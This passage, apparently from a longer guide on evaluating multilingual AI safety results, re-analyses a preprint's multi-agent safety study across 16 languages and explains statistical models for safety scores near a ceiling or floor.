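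The rest of this section uses the subtracted changes, which change the set of small rises to explain. CPI rose in eight languages, with the three smallest rises in Italian, Thai and Arabic. Chinese had the second-largest rise and Korean the fifth-largest. All eight rises are modest. The largest is +0.44, in French, while CPI fell by more than 1 in both English and Spanish.

### Thai had room to rise

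Thai had the highest baseline of the 16 languages, but the intermediate doses show that it was not at a ceiling.

| | P00 | P30 | P50 | P70 | P100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai CPI | +2.48 | +3.17 | +3.17 | +3.25 | +2.53 |
| Korean CPI | −3.02 | −3.02 | −3.05 | −3.22 | −2.85 |

Another condition averaged 3.25, so 2.48 was not close to the highest possible CPI for Thai. The CPI could have risen by at least 0.77, about fifteen times the observed change of 0.05.

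Fukui ran the intermediate doses in the later stage, so something other than the prefix, such as an update to the software that served the model, may have contributed to those high scores. This makes the prefix's effect at 30% or 70% less certain, but it doesn't affect the question of a ceiling, because the index recorded the higher values whatever their cause. A general shift between stages is also unlikely to fully explain the high scores, since the three intermediate doses averaged 0.69 above the two outer ones in Thai but only 0.14 above them across all 16 languages.

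The parts of the index also had room to change. By the arithmetic explained below, about 12% of Thai utterances contained monologue at baseline, far below the limit of 100%. The number of protective words could also have fallen, because the Thai agents' CPI and DI imply an average of at least 53 per run, even if the agents had used no sexual words.

The simplest reading of the Thai change is that giving the prefix to all ten agents made almost no difference to CPI. This doesn't explain why giving it to three, five or seven agents seemed to make a considerable difference. Fukui found a roughly linear relationship between dose and CPI for the languages combined, but Thai does not follow it.

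### Korean was at a floor, but only in one part

Adding the two indices cancels the word counts:

CPI + DI = 2 × z(monologue)

Subtracting DI from CPI cancels the monologue term instead, leaving twice the word balance, defined here as z(sexual) minus z(protective). The word balance falls when agents use fewer sexual words or more protective ones, so a fall is an improvement.

In Korean at P00, CPI was −3.019 and DI was +0.835. Half their sum is −1.092, which gives a monologue share of 4.34 + 3.80 × (−1.092), or about 0.2%. The same calculation works for any language at P00 and P100, the two conditions for which the table gives DI. The results agree with the preprint where they can be checked. The average change in z(monologue) is +0.50 for the CPI-up group and −0.06 for the CPI-down group, as in Fukui's component breakdown.

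Here are the results for Korean, the three languages with the next-lowest shares, and Thai and English for comparison. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Language | Monologue at P00 | Monologue at P100 | Change in z(monologue) | Change in word balance | Change in CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.2% | 2.2% | +0.53 | −0.35 | +0.17 |
| Chinese | 0.6% | 3.9% | +0.86 | −0.52 | +0.33 |
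| French | 0.8% | 4.0% | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.44 |
| Italian | 1.6% | 2.4% | +0.21 | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| Thai | 12.4% | 12.5% | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| English | 4.4% | 3.0% | −0.37 | −0.67 | −1.03 |

Korean did start near a floor. Only about four of the roughly 2,250 utterances in its 15 baseline runs contained monologue. Its z(monologue) was −1.09, just above the lowest possible value of −1.14.

The four languages with the lowest baseline shares are all in the CPI-up group. If group membership were unrelated to monologue, this would happen about 4% of the time. That figure makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because the cutoff of four was chosen after the data were seen, and the fifth-lowest language, Spanish, is in the CPI-down group.

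The floor may have contributed to this pattern by limiting how far monologue scores could fall in some languages. CPI fell in English partly because z(monologue) fell by 0.37. In Korean, z(monologue) could have fallen by only 0.05, in Chinese by 0.16 and in French by 0.22. An intervention that reduced monologue equally in all languages on a latent scale would therefore lower CPI more in English than in these three.

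But the floor cannot have put the four languages in the CPI-up group, because a floor can at most hold the monologue share constant. If the share had stayed constant, only the word balance would have changed, and CPI would have fallen by 0.35 in Korean, 0.52 in Chinese, 0.40 in French and 0.20 in Italian, which would have put all four in the CPI-down group. They are in the CPI-up group because their agents produced more monologue with the prefix than without it.

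Another floor, in the count of sexual words, could still affect the Korean result. CPI and DI together give the word balance but not the two counts behind it, so the number of sexual words is unknown. If the Korean word list caught very few of the sexual terms that agents used, the count may have started near zero and missed part of a real improvement. The missed part would need to exceed 0.17 standard deviations, or about 16 words per run, to change the sign of the Korean result.

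Korean attaches endings to words, so a poor word list is a realistic worry. Fukui had a language model translate the lists and adapted them for languages with many word forms. He writes in one place that no native speaker reviewed the translations, but elsewhere that native speakers were consulted on the lists.

Korean CPI was slightly below its baseline at every intermediate dose, by up to 0.21, so the index as a whole still had room to fall in Korean. If Fukui had sorted the languages by their scores at P70 instead of P100, Korean would have been in the CPI-down group. The average over the four doses with the prefix is −3.04, almost the same as the −3.02 without it.

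### How much of this could be chance

The preprint gives no standard deviation for any of the 80 combinations of language and dose, so a reader cannot calculate a proper confidence interval for any one language. The reader can still estimate a rough average, because the norms contain information about the spread.

If Fukui calculated the norms from whole runs, each standardised part should have a variance of 1 across all first-stage runs. For monologue, differences between the 32 first-stage averages (16 languages, each at P00 and P100) account for about 0.60 of this variance. The remaining 0.40 comes from differences between runs in the same language and condition, so the typical standard deviation of those runs is √0.40, or 0.63. With 15 runs in each condition, the standard error of a change in z(monologue) is 0.63 × √(2/15), or about 0.23.

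The same calculation for CPI gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 and a standard error of about 0.4, allowing for the weak correlations Fukui reports between CPI's parts. The 95% interval for the Korean change would run from roughly −0.6 to +0.9. Even if the prefix really lowered Korean CPI by 0.3, more than one experiment in five would show a rise.

By this estimate, none of the eight rises in CPI is clearly different from zero. The largest, in French, is little more than one standard error, while the falls in English and Spanish are each more than two and a half. Fukui's regression leads to a similar conclusion. The slope for the CPI-up group was not significant, and he describes the result as a safety effect that works in one group and is effectively absent in the other, rather than as two opposite effects of similar strength.

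The rises in monologue are harder to attribute to chance. They are more than three and a half standard errors in Chinese and French and 2.3 in Korean, but less than one in Italian. The composite obscures these rises because the word balance moved in the opposite direction and added noise.

These figures use the same average spread for every language, but the true spread surely varies. In Korean, the spread must have been very small at baseline, when all 15 runs together contained about four cases of monologue. At P100 they contained about 49. If each run contributed about three of the extra 45, the rise is well supported. But each run has 150 utterances, so a single run could have produced all 45. Agents read each other's messages, and once one starts putting thoughts in brackets, others may copy it.

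Monologues clustered in the two-language experiment. In the Japanese groups where all agents had the prefix, 93 of 134 monologues came at the fourth turn, when the script introduced sexual disclosure. Treating the 2,250 Korean utterances as independent would therefore overstate the evidence for a rise.

### Regression to the mean

Korean's very low baseline could also be partly luck. Across the 16 languages, the baseline and the change in z(monologue) correlate at −0.49, so languages with less monologue at first tended to gain more.

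Regression to the mean probably explains only a small part of this. The standard deviation between runs is 0.63, so chance accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the baselines (a reliability of about 0.96). Chance alone would produce a correlation of about −0.14. For Korean, the expected regression is about 0.04, less than a tenth of the observed rise of 0.53.

With only 16 languages, the correlation of −0.49 is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.79 to just above zero, so the correlation is compatible with regression to the mean alone. The main evidence against that explanation is that the baselines are stable. Monologue at P00 and at P100 have a correlation of about 0.90 across languages, even though the prefix changed Monologue considerably in some of them.

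### If the rise in monologue is real

A real increase in bracketed text seems to be the best explanation for the Chinese and French results, and a plausible one for the Korean result. The increase does not necessarily mean that the agents behaved worse. Fukui interprets monologue as withdrawal, comparing the agents to a patient in group therapy who stops contributing and retreats into self-talk. In his account, the prefix creates an inner conflict that the agents cannot resolve.

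A more ordinary explanation is that some agents may have written down a check that the prefix told them to make internally. The prefix ends with a "Self-Monitoring Protocol" that tells the agent to check its answer before every response, for example by asking whether it is giving in to social pressure. If an agent wrote this check in brackets, the text would count as monologue, and so towards pathology, even though the agent was following the safety instruction. The instruction does not always increase monologue, which fell in English, German and Spanish, but a model might handle it differently depending on the language of the conversation.

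The increase might also come from punctuation. Chinese text usually has wider bracket characters than English. If the program detected only English brackets, and an English prefix led the model to use them more often, the measured share would rise without any other change in what the agents wrote. Fukui does not specify which characters the program searched for.

He compared the program's results with human labels for 200 randomly chosen utterances and found good agreement on all three measures. But he gives no breakdown by language, and at the Korean baseline rate, even 200 Korean utterances would probably include no monologue. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) describes a version of the simulation that records public talk, private monologue and whispers in separate channels, so there is no need to guess from punctuation which text is private.

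The definition of pathology also affects how to read *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), which used these indices to study groups of agents under a hidden orchestrator. Average CPI was +1.94 when the agents had no alignment instructions and +1.08 when they had heavy ones. The paper interprets this to mean that the instructions did not increase the collective problem but redirected it into individual dissociation, which DI measures. If both indices use the same formulas as in Fukui's study, the formulas themselves produce some of this shift. Protective speech lowers CPI and raises DI by the same amount, so agents who protect each other more will seem to exchange one disorder for another.

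An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity in the 16-language study by reporting the three parts separately. In Korean, the balance of sexual and protective words improved by 0.35, which is the direction the prefix was meant to move it. Monologue rose by 0.53, which could reflect withdrawal, obedience, punctuation or one unusual run.

Fukui has deposited the extracted measures, word lists, conversation logs and analysis scripts on Zenodo, a public research archive. The Korean logs are the place to start, because a Korean speaker could read the roughly 49 bracketed passages at P100 in an afternoon. The run-level scores would show how many of the 15 groups produced those passages, and the sexual-word counts would show whether that part of the index was already at zero.

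## Test the group pattern with checks that it could fail

None of the eight rises in CPI is clearly different from zero, but the CPI-up and CPI-down languages could still differ as groups. Fukui ran several sensitivity analyses on that difference. In one, he excluded languages he considered extreme at baseline to deal with ceiling and floor effects, and the two groups stayed completely separate. That result was guaranteed, because he had sorted the languages by the same changes he then compared.

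### Three conditions for a useful check

A sensitivity analysis repeats an analysis under another defensible assumption. Morris, Kahan and White (2014), in *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials*, give three questions for deciding whether such a repeat is worth doing. They wrote for medical trials but say the questions also help with other kinds of study.

1. Does the new analysis address the same question as the main one?
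2. Could it reach a different conclusion?
3. If it did, would there be real doubt about which of the two to believe?

All three answers have to be yes. The first condition rules out comparisons that look like repeats but measure different quantities. In one of the trials that Morris and colleagues discuss, researchers invited men to an ultrasound scan and 20% did not accept. The effect of the invitation and the effect of the scan on men who would attend are different quantities, so a gap between them is no reason to doubt either. Similarly, a model's refusal rate on all harmful prompts can differ from its rate on those it understood without either being wrong.

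The second condition matters most for the 16-language study. Morris and colleagues describe a researcher who compares two groups with a t-test, using only the participants with complete data, and then fills in the missing values and tests again. If the method for filling them in relies on the same assumptions as the t-test, the two results will be almost identical because the researcher has in effect run the same analysis twice. They call such checks dangerous because they give false reassurance. They suggest trying to invent a dataset in which the two analyses disagree, and consider the check useless if nobody can.

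Some analyses fail the third condition. For example, an evaluator who has allowed for the similarity between answers to the same prompt gains nothing by repeating the test as if the answers were independent, because the first result should be believed even if the second differs.

### Why the groups always stay separate

Circular analysis uses the same data to choose or define something and then to test it. Suppose a school gives 16 pupils extra lessons, groups them by whether their marks rose or fell, and then tests whether the two groups differ in how much their marks changed. The test will find a difference even if the lessons did nothing and the marks moved at random.

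Fukui's comparison of the groups has the same structure. He sorted the languages by whether CPI rose or fell between P00 (no agents with the prefix) and P100 (all ten), then compared those same changes with a Mann-Whitney test. The test pairs every language in one group with every language in the other, and its statistic U counts the pairs in the reverse of the expected order. Every CPI-up language has a change above zero and every CPI-down language has one below, so no pair is reversed and U is 0. Leaving out languages only removes pairs, so U stays at 0.

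The p-value then depends only on the group sizes. Sixteen languages can form two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, and two of these separate the changes completely, one in each direction. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/12,870. The table gives the same calculation for each of Fukui's exclusions.

| Languages left out | CPI-up and CPI-down languages remaining | Possible divisions | Exact p-value |
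|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 and 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |
| Thai, Turkish | 7 and 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |
| Thai, Korean | 6 and 8 | 3,003 | 0.0007 |
| Thai, Korean, Russian, English | 6 and 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

The values in this table depend only on which languages ended up in which group. No set of results could have changed them, so these tests fail the second condition.

The choice of exclusions is also odd. The main text names Thai and Korean as the languages with ceiling or floor effects, while the supplement names Thai and Turkish. The main text later describes Thai, Korean, Russian and English as the four languages with extreme baselines, but Russian started at +0.41, and 11 of the other 15 languages started further from zero. Arabic had the third most extreme baseline, at +1.86, but was never excluded.

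Fukui adds that leaving out Thai and Korean did not change the main results of his regression models. This is a better check because those results could have changed, but he does not give the new estimates.

### An effect size that noise would produce

The separation also looks large. Psychologists usually call a Cohen's d of 0.8 a large effect, and Fukui's is 2.663.

Grouping random numbers by sign gives almost the same value. If the changes follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the positive ones average 0.80 and the negative ones −0.80, so the group means are 1.60 apart. The standard deviation within each group is 0.60, because each group contains half of the curve. Dividing 1.60 by 0.60 gives a d of about 2.65.

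Sorting by sign would also give about 2.65 if the prefix had real effects that varied smoothly from one language to the next. The value therefore doesn't show whether Fukui's changes are real effects or noise, or whether languages fall into two kinds.

If the languages fell into two distinct kinds, there would probably be a clear gap between the smallest rise and the smallest fall. The gap between Italian (+0.01) and Swedish (−0.13) is 0.15, but three other gaps in the list are wider. The widest, 0.34, is between Russian and English, which are both in the CPI-down group.

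A more basic check, which doesn't require grouping the languages, is whether the prefix's effect on CPI differed between them. The 16 changes have a standard deviation of 0.46. With about 15 runs per condition, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.40, based on the previous section's rough estimate of the spread between runs. A chi-square test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.2. The data are therefore compatible with the same small effect in every language, a fall of about 0.17, but also with moderate differences between languages that 15 runs per condition would not show clearly.

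The changes in z(monologue), by contrast, have a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with about 0.23 expected from chance, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.001. The prefix seems to have affected the use of bracketed or asterisked text more in some languages than in others. Both tests assume that every language has the same spread between runs, so someone with the run-level scores should repeat them.

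### Monologue and the 27 weightings

Fukui also broke the difference between the groups into its components. This check is more informative because it could have come out in several ways. In the table, protective words have a minus sign because they lower CPI.

| Part of CPI | Average change, CPI-up group | Average change, CPI-down group | Contribution to the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
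| Monologue | +0.50 | −0.06 | +0.56 |
| Sexual words | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Protective words (minus) | −0.08 | −0.27 | +0.19 |
| CPI | +0.19 | −0.53 | +0.72 |

Monologue accounts for 77% of the gap and protective words for 27%. Only monologue differs significantly between the groups (d = 2.23, p = 0.003), and Fukui concludes from this that monologue alone drives the split. That conclusion is a little too strong, since with eight languages per group, a real contribution from protective words could fail to reach significance.

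The p-value for monologue is also too small, because monologue is part of the total used to group the languages. If the three parts of that total were independent noise of equal size, sorting languages by the total would give each part a d of about 1. Monologue's d is well above that, which fits the evidence that its changes really vary between languages.

Next, Fukui recalculated CPI using all 27 ways of giving its three components weights of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. (Three of these weight every component equally and so produce the same d, which leaves 25 distinct versions.) The original groups differed significantly in all 27, with d between 1.25 and 3.05. He concludes that the split does not depend on favouring any one component.

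The two original groups differ under every weighting he tried. But his main claim, that the prefix made CPI rise in one group and fall in the other, depends heavily on the weight of monologue. The average CPI and DI values in the supplement are enough to recalculate the changes if the two word counts have equal weight, and both keep a weight of 1 in the table below.

| Weight of monologue | Languages in which the index rises | Average change, CPI-up group | Average change, CPI-down group |
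|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | +0.44 | −0.56 |
| 1 (as published) | 8 | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.48 |

With half the weight on monologue, the index rises only in French, Japanese and Thai, and by no more than 0.05. Fukui assigned languages to groups by the sign of the change, so five of the eight CPI-up languages switch groups. He writes in the supplement that no combination of weights reverses the group assignment, but by his own averages this one does.

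He did not try a weight of zero. Without monologue, the index improves in 15 of the 16 languages. The exception is Thai, where it rises by 0.01. The prefix appears to have shifted the balance between sexual and protective words in the intended direction in almost every language.

A weight of zero meets all three conditions. The question is still whether the prefix made group behaviour worse, the answer could differ and does, and it is unclear which version to believe. This is because bracketed text might show withdrawal, or might only show an agent writing out the check that the prefix told it to make. Morris and colleagues give a similar example from a trial of a course for people with chronic pain. Some participants might have misread which end of a 0 to 10 scale was bad, so the researchers planned to reverse suspicious answers and repeat the analysis.

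The amount of training data might also explain the split. To test this, Fukui divided the languages at the median by how much text each has in CC-100, a large collection of web pages. This division agreed with his groups for 10 of the 16 languages, compared with eight expected by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.619). The check is fair because it could have found a match, but it is weak because 14 of the 16 languages would have had to agree to reach significance. If noise put some languages in the wrong group, even the true explanation would match the groups poorly.

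### The registered interaction test

The strongest statistical result in this part of the preprint comes from a test that Fukui registered, along with the two groups, before he ran the intermediate doses (P30, P50 and P70). He predicted that CPI would change with dose at different rates in the two groups. The estimated difference in slope (the interaction) was 0.684 (p = 0.0003).

Registration prevents a researcher from changing the groups after seeing the new runs, but it does not make the test independent of the old runs. The preprint doesn't state outright which runs went into this test, but they almost certainly include the P00 and P100 runs that defined the groups. Fukui reports slopes of +0.20 and −0.49, which match lines through the averages at all five doses, whereas lines through the three new doses alone have slopes of +0.27 and −0.25.

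Those runs also have the most influence on the result. A dose's influence on a slope grows with the square of its distance from the average dose of 50%. P00 and P100 are 50 points from the average, P30 and P70 are 20 points from it, and P50 is at the average. The old runs therefore supply 2,500/(2,500 + 400), or 86%, of the information about each slope, and they account for about 90% of the estimated interaction.

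If the prefix had exactly the same effect in every language, chance would still spread the changes with a standard deviation of about 0.40. Sorting them by sign would then put the groups about 0.64 apart, compared with the observed 0.72. Over five doses, this false difference would appear as an interaction of about 0.55. The standard error implied by Fukui's p-value is about 0.19, so an interaction of that size would have a p-value of about 0.004. So a study in which language made no difference would usually produce a highly significant interaction.

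The test also uses runs as its units when it should use languages. Fukui describes a mixed model with a random intercept for each run, which lets each run have its own level. But each run has only one CPI score, so the intercept adds nothing, and the model treats the 1,174 runs as independent. He mentions no term for language. The small standard error suggests that the model did somehow remove differences in average CPI between languages, so the description may be incomplete. Even so, the model as described doesn't allow the prefix's effect to vary among the languages within a group. A conclusion about kinds of language has a sample of only eight languages per group, however many runs each language contributes.

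### A comparison that the groups could fail

The new runs allow a cleaner test, which keeps the groups that Fukui registered and compares the change in CPI from P30 to P70, two doses that were not used to form the groups. If the groups are real and CPI changes steadily with dose, CPI should rise between these doses in the CPI-up languages and fall in the others. Fukui does not report this comparison, so the figures below are differences between the averages in his supplement.

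| CPI-up language | P70 minus P30 | CPI-down language | P70 minus P30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +1.09 | Spanish | −0.88 |
| Japanese | +0.36 | Portuguese | −0.22 |
| Dutch | +0.10 | Russian | −0.18 |
| Thai | +0.08 | Polish | −0.13 |
| Italian | +0.01 | English | −0.10 |
| French | +0.01 | Swedish | −0.06 |
| Korean | −0.20 | German | +0.23 |
| Chinese | −0.59 | Turkish | +0.52 |
| **Average** | **+0.11** | **Average** | **−0.10** |

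Both group averages changed in the predicted direction, as did six of the eight languages in each group, although the Italian and French rises are close to zero. The groups now overlap, with a Mann-Whitney U of 22 out of 64 pairs, where 32 would mean no difference, and a p-value of about 0.3. Fisher's exact test, using only the direction of each change, gives a p-value of 0.13. These results are weak evidence that the pattern is real.

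Comparing P70 with P00 instead would be a mistake, even though the two doses are further apart. A language whose P00 score was low by chance would be more likely to end up in the CPI-up group, and the same low score would make its P70 score look like a rise. If there were no real effects, about half of the false separation between the groups would carry over to this comparison.

The comparison of P30 with P70 had little power. If the full difference of 0.72 between the groups were real and grew evenly with dose, 40% of it, or 0.29, should appear between these two doses. The observed difference of 0.21 is reasonably close to that. But noise between runs alone gives it a standard error of about 0.20, so a real difference of 0.29 would be significant only about 30% of the time. The nonsignificant result therefore counts only slightly against Fukui's groups.

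The exclusions become informative once the test can fail. The next table repeats all three of Fukui's and adds three others.

| Languages left out | CPI-up average minus CPI-down average | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.21 | 0.33 |
| Thai, Korean | +0.26 | 0.23 |
| Thai, Turkish | +0.30 | 0.21 |
| Thai, Korean, Russian, English | +0.25 | 0.39 |
| Korean, Chinese, French (least monologue at baseline) | +0.43 | 0.07 |
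| Arabic | +0.07 | 0.54 |
| Arabic, Spanish | −0.04 | 0.80 |

Leaving out Thai and Korean, the two languages Fukui suspected of ceiling and floor effects, makes the difference slightly larger, so they did not create it. Leaving out the three languages closest to the floor for monologue doubles the difference. But it falls by two thirds without Arabic and disappears without Arabic and Spanish, the languages with the largest changes in the predicted directions. An analyst could therefore choose exclusions to get a particular answer, and the added exclusions are open to that suspicion because they were chosen after the data were available.

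Repeating the first stage would be far more informative. With the registered groups and 15 new runs per language at each of P00 and P100 (480 runs in total), a true difference of 0.72 would reach significance about 95% of the time, and a difference half that size about 44%. These figures apply only to the 16 languages in the study.

The evidence of a difference between the two groups is strongest for monologue, and checking it requires no new runs. Readers cannot calculate the difference at the intermediate doses from the printed averages, but Fukui deposited the run-level measures, so comparing monologue in the two groups at P30 and P70 would take a few lines of code.

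### An order of work for other evaluations

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by making the decisions in the following order.

1. Fix the groups before the experiment. If only the results can suggest a grouping, form the groups on one set of runs and test them on another that has its own baseline.

2. Write down the rule for leaving languages out before seeing any changes, and make it a rule that someone else could apply. "Extreme baselines" allowed two different lists in one preprint. A better rule might exclude any language in which more than a stated share of baseline runs have a part of the index at its limit.

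3. Leave out one language at a time and report the full range of results. In the comparison of P30 with P70, the difference runs from 0.07 without Arabic to 0.31 without Chinese. A wide range like this means that the result rests on a few languages.

4. Move doubtful languages to the other group they might belong to. A language with many speakers but little training text, for example, could count as high- or low-resource. If the conclusion survives only one of the classifications, it depends on that choice.

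5. Shuffle the group labels among the languages and recalculate the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. If the groups came from the results, the shuffle has to repeat the sorting too. For Fukui's interaction test, this means randomly relabelling the P00 and P100 runs within each language, recalculating the changes, sorting the languages again and estimating the interaction anew. The real value of 0.684 would then compete with values that also benefited from sorting.

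6. Report every version of the analysis, including those that weaken the result, and mark the ones that were not part of the plan. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting systematic reviews, asks for this. It recommends specifying sensitivity analyses in advance but accepts that unexpected problems can make others necessary.

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, follow several of these steps. They studied comprehension rather than safety. Five models read articles in one of 18 languages and answered questions about them, with the questions and answers always in English. The articles came from a library that Jehovah's Witnesses translate into many languages, including some with very little other text online. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. On the harder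 questions, the average was 0.456 when the article was in English and 0.078 lower when it was in one of 16 target languages.

The researchers tested whether the gap was wider in languages with fewer digital resources. They grouped the languages using a classification that others had published in 2020, so their own results could not influence the groups. The classes run from 0, for the fewest resources, to 5. The correlation between class and gap was −0.59 (p = 0.015), so languages with fewer resources tended to have larger gaps. The published list did not settle the class of Ayacucho Quechua, and the main analysis left it out. Including it in Class 1 changed the correlation to −0.63.

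They also varied several other choices and reported the results together.

| Choice | Main version | Gap | Alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the program could not read | Score of zero | 0.078 | Left out | 0.076 |
| Articles run three times | All runs | 0.078 | First run only | 0.079 |
| Weighting | Each answer equal | 0.078 | Each language equal | 0.077 |
| Source of questions | Written by a model | 0.078 | Written by people | 0.152 |
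| Baseline (languages weighted equally) | English | 0.077 | Portuguese | 0.016 |

By the standard of Morris and colleagues, these checks are not equally valuable. The unreadable answers made up only 0.7% of the total, so leaving them out could hardly have changed the gap. Weighting the languages equally could hardly have changed it either, since most had similar numbers of answers. Adding Quechua to Class 1 was likely to strengthen the correlation, because Quechua had the largest gap of all the target languages and Class 1 is the second-lowest class.

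The comparison with Portuguese instead measures how much models lose beyond what they already lose when moving from English to another well-resourced language. Morris and colleagues would call it a secondary analysis. The result is small, but it matters because it means that most of the gap also appears in Portuguese.

The gap could have disappeared on the questions written by people, but it nearly doubled. This supports the direction of the finding but makes its size much less certain. da Silva and Eicher also repeated the work with three of the models on FLORES-200, an unrelated collection of translated texts. For questions of the same difficulty, the order of the 16 languages by gap was similar in the two collections (correlation 0.76, 95% interval 0.38 to 0.92). That order would probably not have reappeared if it came mostly from noise or from the peculiarities of one publisher's translations.

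## Re-estimate the effect with a model that allows for the limits

All of these checks compare the recorded scores. An evaluator can also fit a statistical model of how a limit affects the scores and use it to estimate the change on the latent scale. Log-odds models suit rates, censored regression suits scores that pile up at a cap, ordinal models suit judge ratings, and item response theory suits results recorded for each prompt.

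No statistical model can recover the size of an effect from a language in which every answer got the same score. If a system refuses 500 of 500 harmful prompts both before and after an intervention, the results fit both no improvement and a very large one. Software may still print an estimate, but that estimate comes from the assumed curve or the prior, which is the analyst's starting assumption about likely effects. An analyst whose prior centres on zero will report an improvement near zero, while one whose prior centres on the average gain in other languages will report roughly that gain from the same data.

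### Log-odds models for rates

Logistic regression, the usual model for rates, adds up three terms for each language:

log-odds of refusal = baseline + shared effect of the intervention + extra effect in this language

The extra effect is the interaction. If it is zero for every language, the intervention shifted all languages equally on the log-odds scale. This interpretation assumes that the logistic curve is right. The standard errors assume independent answers unless the model includes a term for each prompt.

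The method breaks down in a language with no failures, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A common repair is to add a small number to the counts of safe and unsafe answers. Suppose refusals rise from 98 to 100 out of 100. The estimated gain then depends heavily on the number added:

| Added to each count | Estimated gain in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.12 |

Adding 0.5, the most common choice, gives a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 4.7, so the data hardly constrain the effect. This adjustment can even create an effect. If a model has no failures in 100 answers before the intervention and none in 200 after it, adding 0.5 produces a gain of 0.69 solely because the second sample is larger.

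A hierarchical model avoids the arbitrary constant by assuming that the effects in different languages come from one distribution. It pulls each language's estimate towards the average, most strongly where the data are least informative. This is a good way to estimate the average effect. But a language with no failures in either arm will get an estimate close to the average of the others, and citing that estimate as evidence that the intervention worked equally well there would be circular. Evaluators should mark such languages in their results and give the upper bound on the failure rate in each arm.

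### Censored regression for scores at a cap

Tobit regression, which Wang and Li apply to capped scores, treats a score at the cap as "this much or more". It uses the actual value of each rating below the cap, and for each capped rating it uses only the probability that the latent value is above the cap. It finds the latent average and spread that make the whole set of ratings most likely.

Suppose the maximum rating is 5, the latent standard deviation is 1, and the share of ratings at the maximum rises from 50% to 69%. The average rating rises by only 0.2, from 4.60 to 4.80. With enough data, a Tobit model would estimate latent averages of about 5 and 5.5, a shift of 0.5.

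A Tobit model can estimate the effect beyond the scale's limits only if the hidden part of the distribution continues the normal curve that fits the visible part. Safety scores often violate this assumption. A language model may give a stock refusal to 80% of prompts, always rated 5, and answer the rest with varying degrees of caution. If an intervention turns half of the remaining answers into stock refusals, a Tobit model will represent this as a shift in every answer, although 90% of the answers got the same rating as before. It would be better to model how often the language model refuses separately from how safe its other answers are.

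A Tobit estimate is also hard to interpret if the top rating means "completely safe". No answer can be safer than that, so a latent value above the top rating doesn't correspond to any difference a user would notice. The standard Tobit model also assumes the same spread of errors in every language and condition, which is false if an intervention makes a system less consistent.

Evaluators should fit the model to individual ratings rather than averages. If nine of ten ratings are 5 and the other is 4, the average is 4.9, which the model would treat as a fully observed score because it is below the cap. This would be a problem in Mehmetcik's crisis games, where many single-round ratings were at the maximum but the analysis used averages over whole games.

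### Ordinal models for judge ratings

On a judge's scale, the step from 4 to 5 may be a larger or smaller improvement than the step from 1 to 2. An ordinal model estimates from the data where the cut points between scores lie on the latent scale. An answer gets a 4, for example, if its latent value lies between the third and fourth cut points.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend such models over averaging the grades. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", a common type of rating scale, and found that every article with ordinal data had treated the grades as ordinary numbers. They showed that doing so can lead researchers to find a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or get its direction wrong.

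The invented example below shows two of them. The cut points are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

| Language | Latent average | Latent standard deviation | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1 | 4.32 |
| B | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| C | 4.8 | 2 | 4.13 |

A and B are equally safe on average, but B's grades are lower because its answers vary more and the best ones cannot score above the top grade. C is safer than A on the latent scale but has a lower average grade. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* reports the same errors for interactions, which an evaluator estimates when comparing groups of languages. Averaging several ratings does not help, because each contains the same distortion.

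An ordinal model can avoid these errors if the analyst lets the spread differ between languages. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit Bayesian ordinal models in R.

However, an ordinal model can't detect a judge that is more lenient in one language. If FlowJudge gives Farsi answers higher grades than they deserve, lower cut points for Farsi would explain the grades as well as safer answers would. An analyst who assumes the same cut points in both languages will mistake leniency for safety. The estimated change within a language is less vulnerable to this error, because the error cancels out on the latent scale if the judge is equally lenient before and after the intervention. It doesn't cancel out in the average grades.

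The model also needs the judge to use several grades. If a judge gives only 1s and 5s, the grades are in effect a yes-or-no score, and the analyst cannot estimate the spread separately from the average.

### Item response theory for prompt-level results

Item response theory centers on differences between prompts, which the models above can also include. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University applied it to multilingual safety in May 2026. They tested 16 language models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four levels of randomness in word choice, which gave 61 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses.

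Their model gives the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function. The terms are:

- θ, the general robustness of the configuration;
- δ, how much more or less robust that configuration is in this language;
- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English, where a harder prompt is one that is less likely to get a safe answer;
- γ, the extra difficulty of the language for all configurations and prompts;
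- τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language;
- α, how sharply the prompt separates robust configurations from weak ones.

The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero for English. If α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 1, the English prompt gets a safe answer 73% of the time. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.2 and τ is 1.5 in Swahili, the total in the brackets falls from 1 to −1 and the rate falls to 27%. Without τ, the rate would be 62%, so most of the drop is specific to this prompt, and its translation is worth checking as a possible cause. The five largest values of τ in the study were all for the question about hot-wiring a car, each in a different language.

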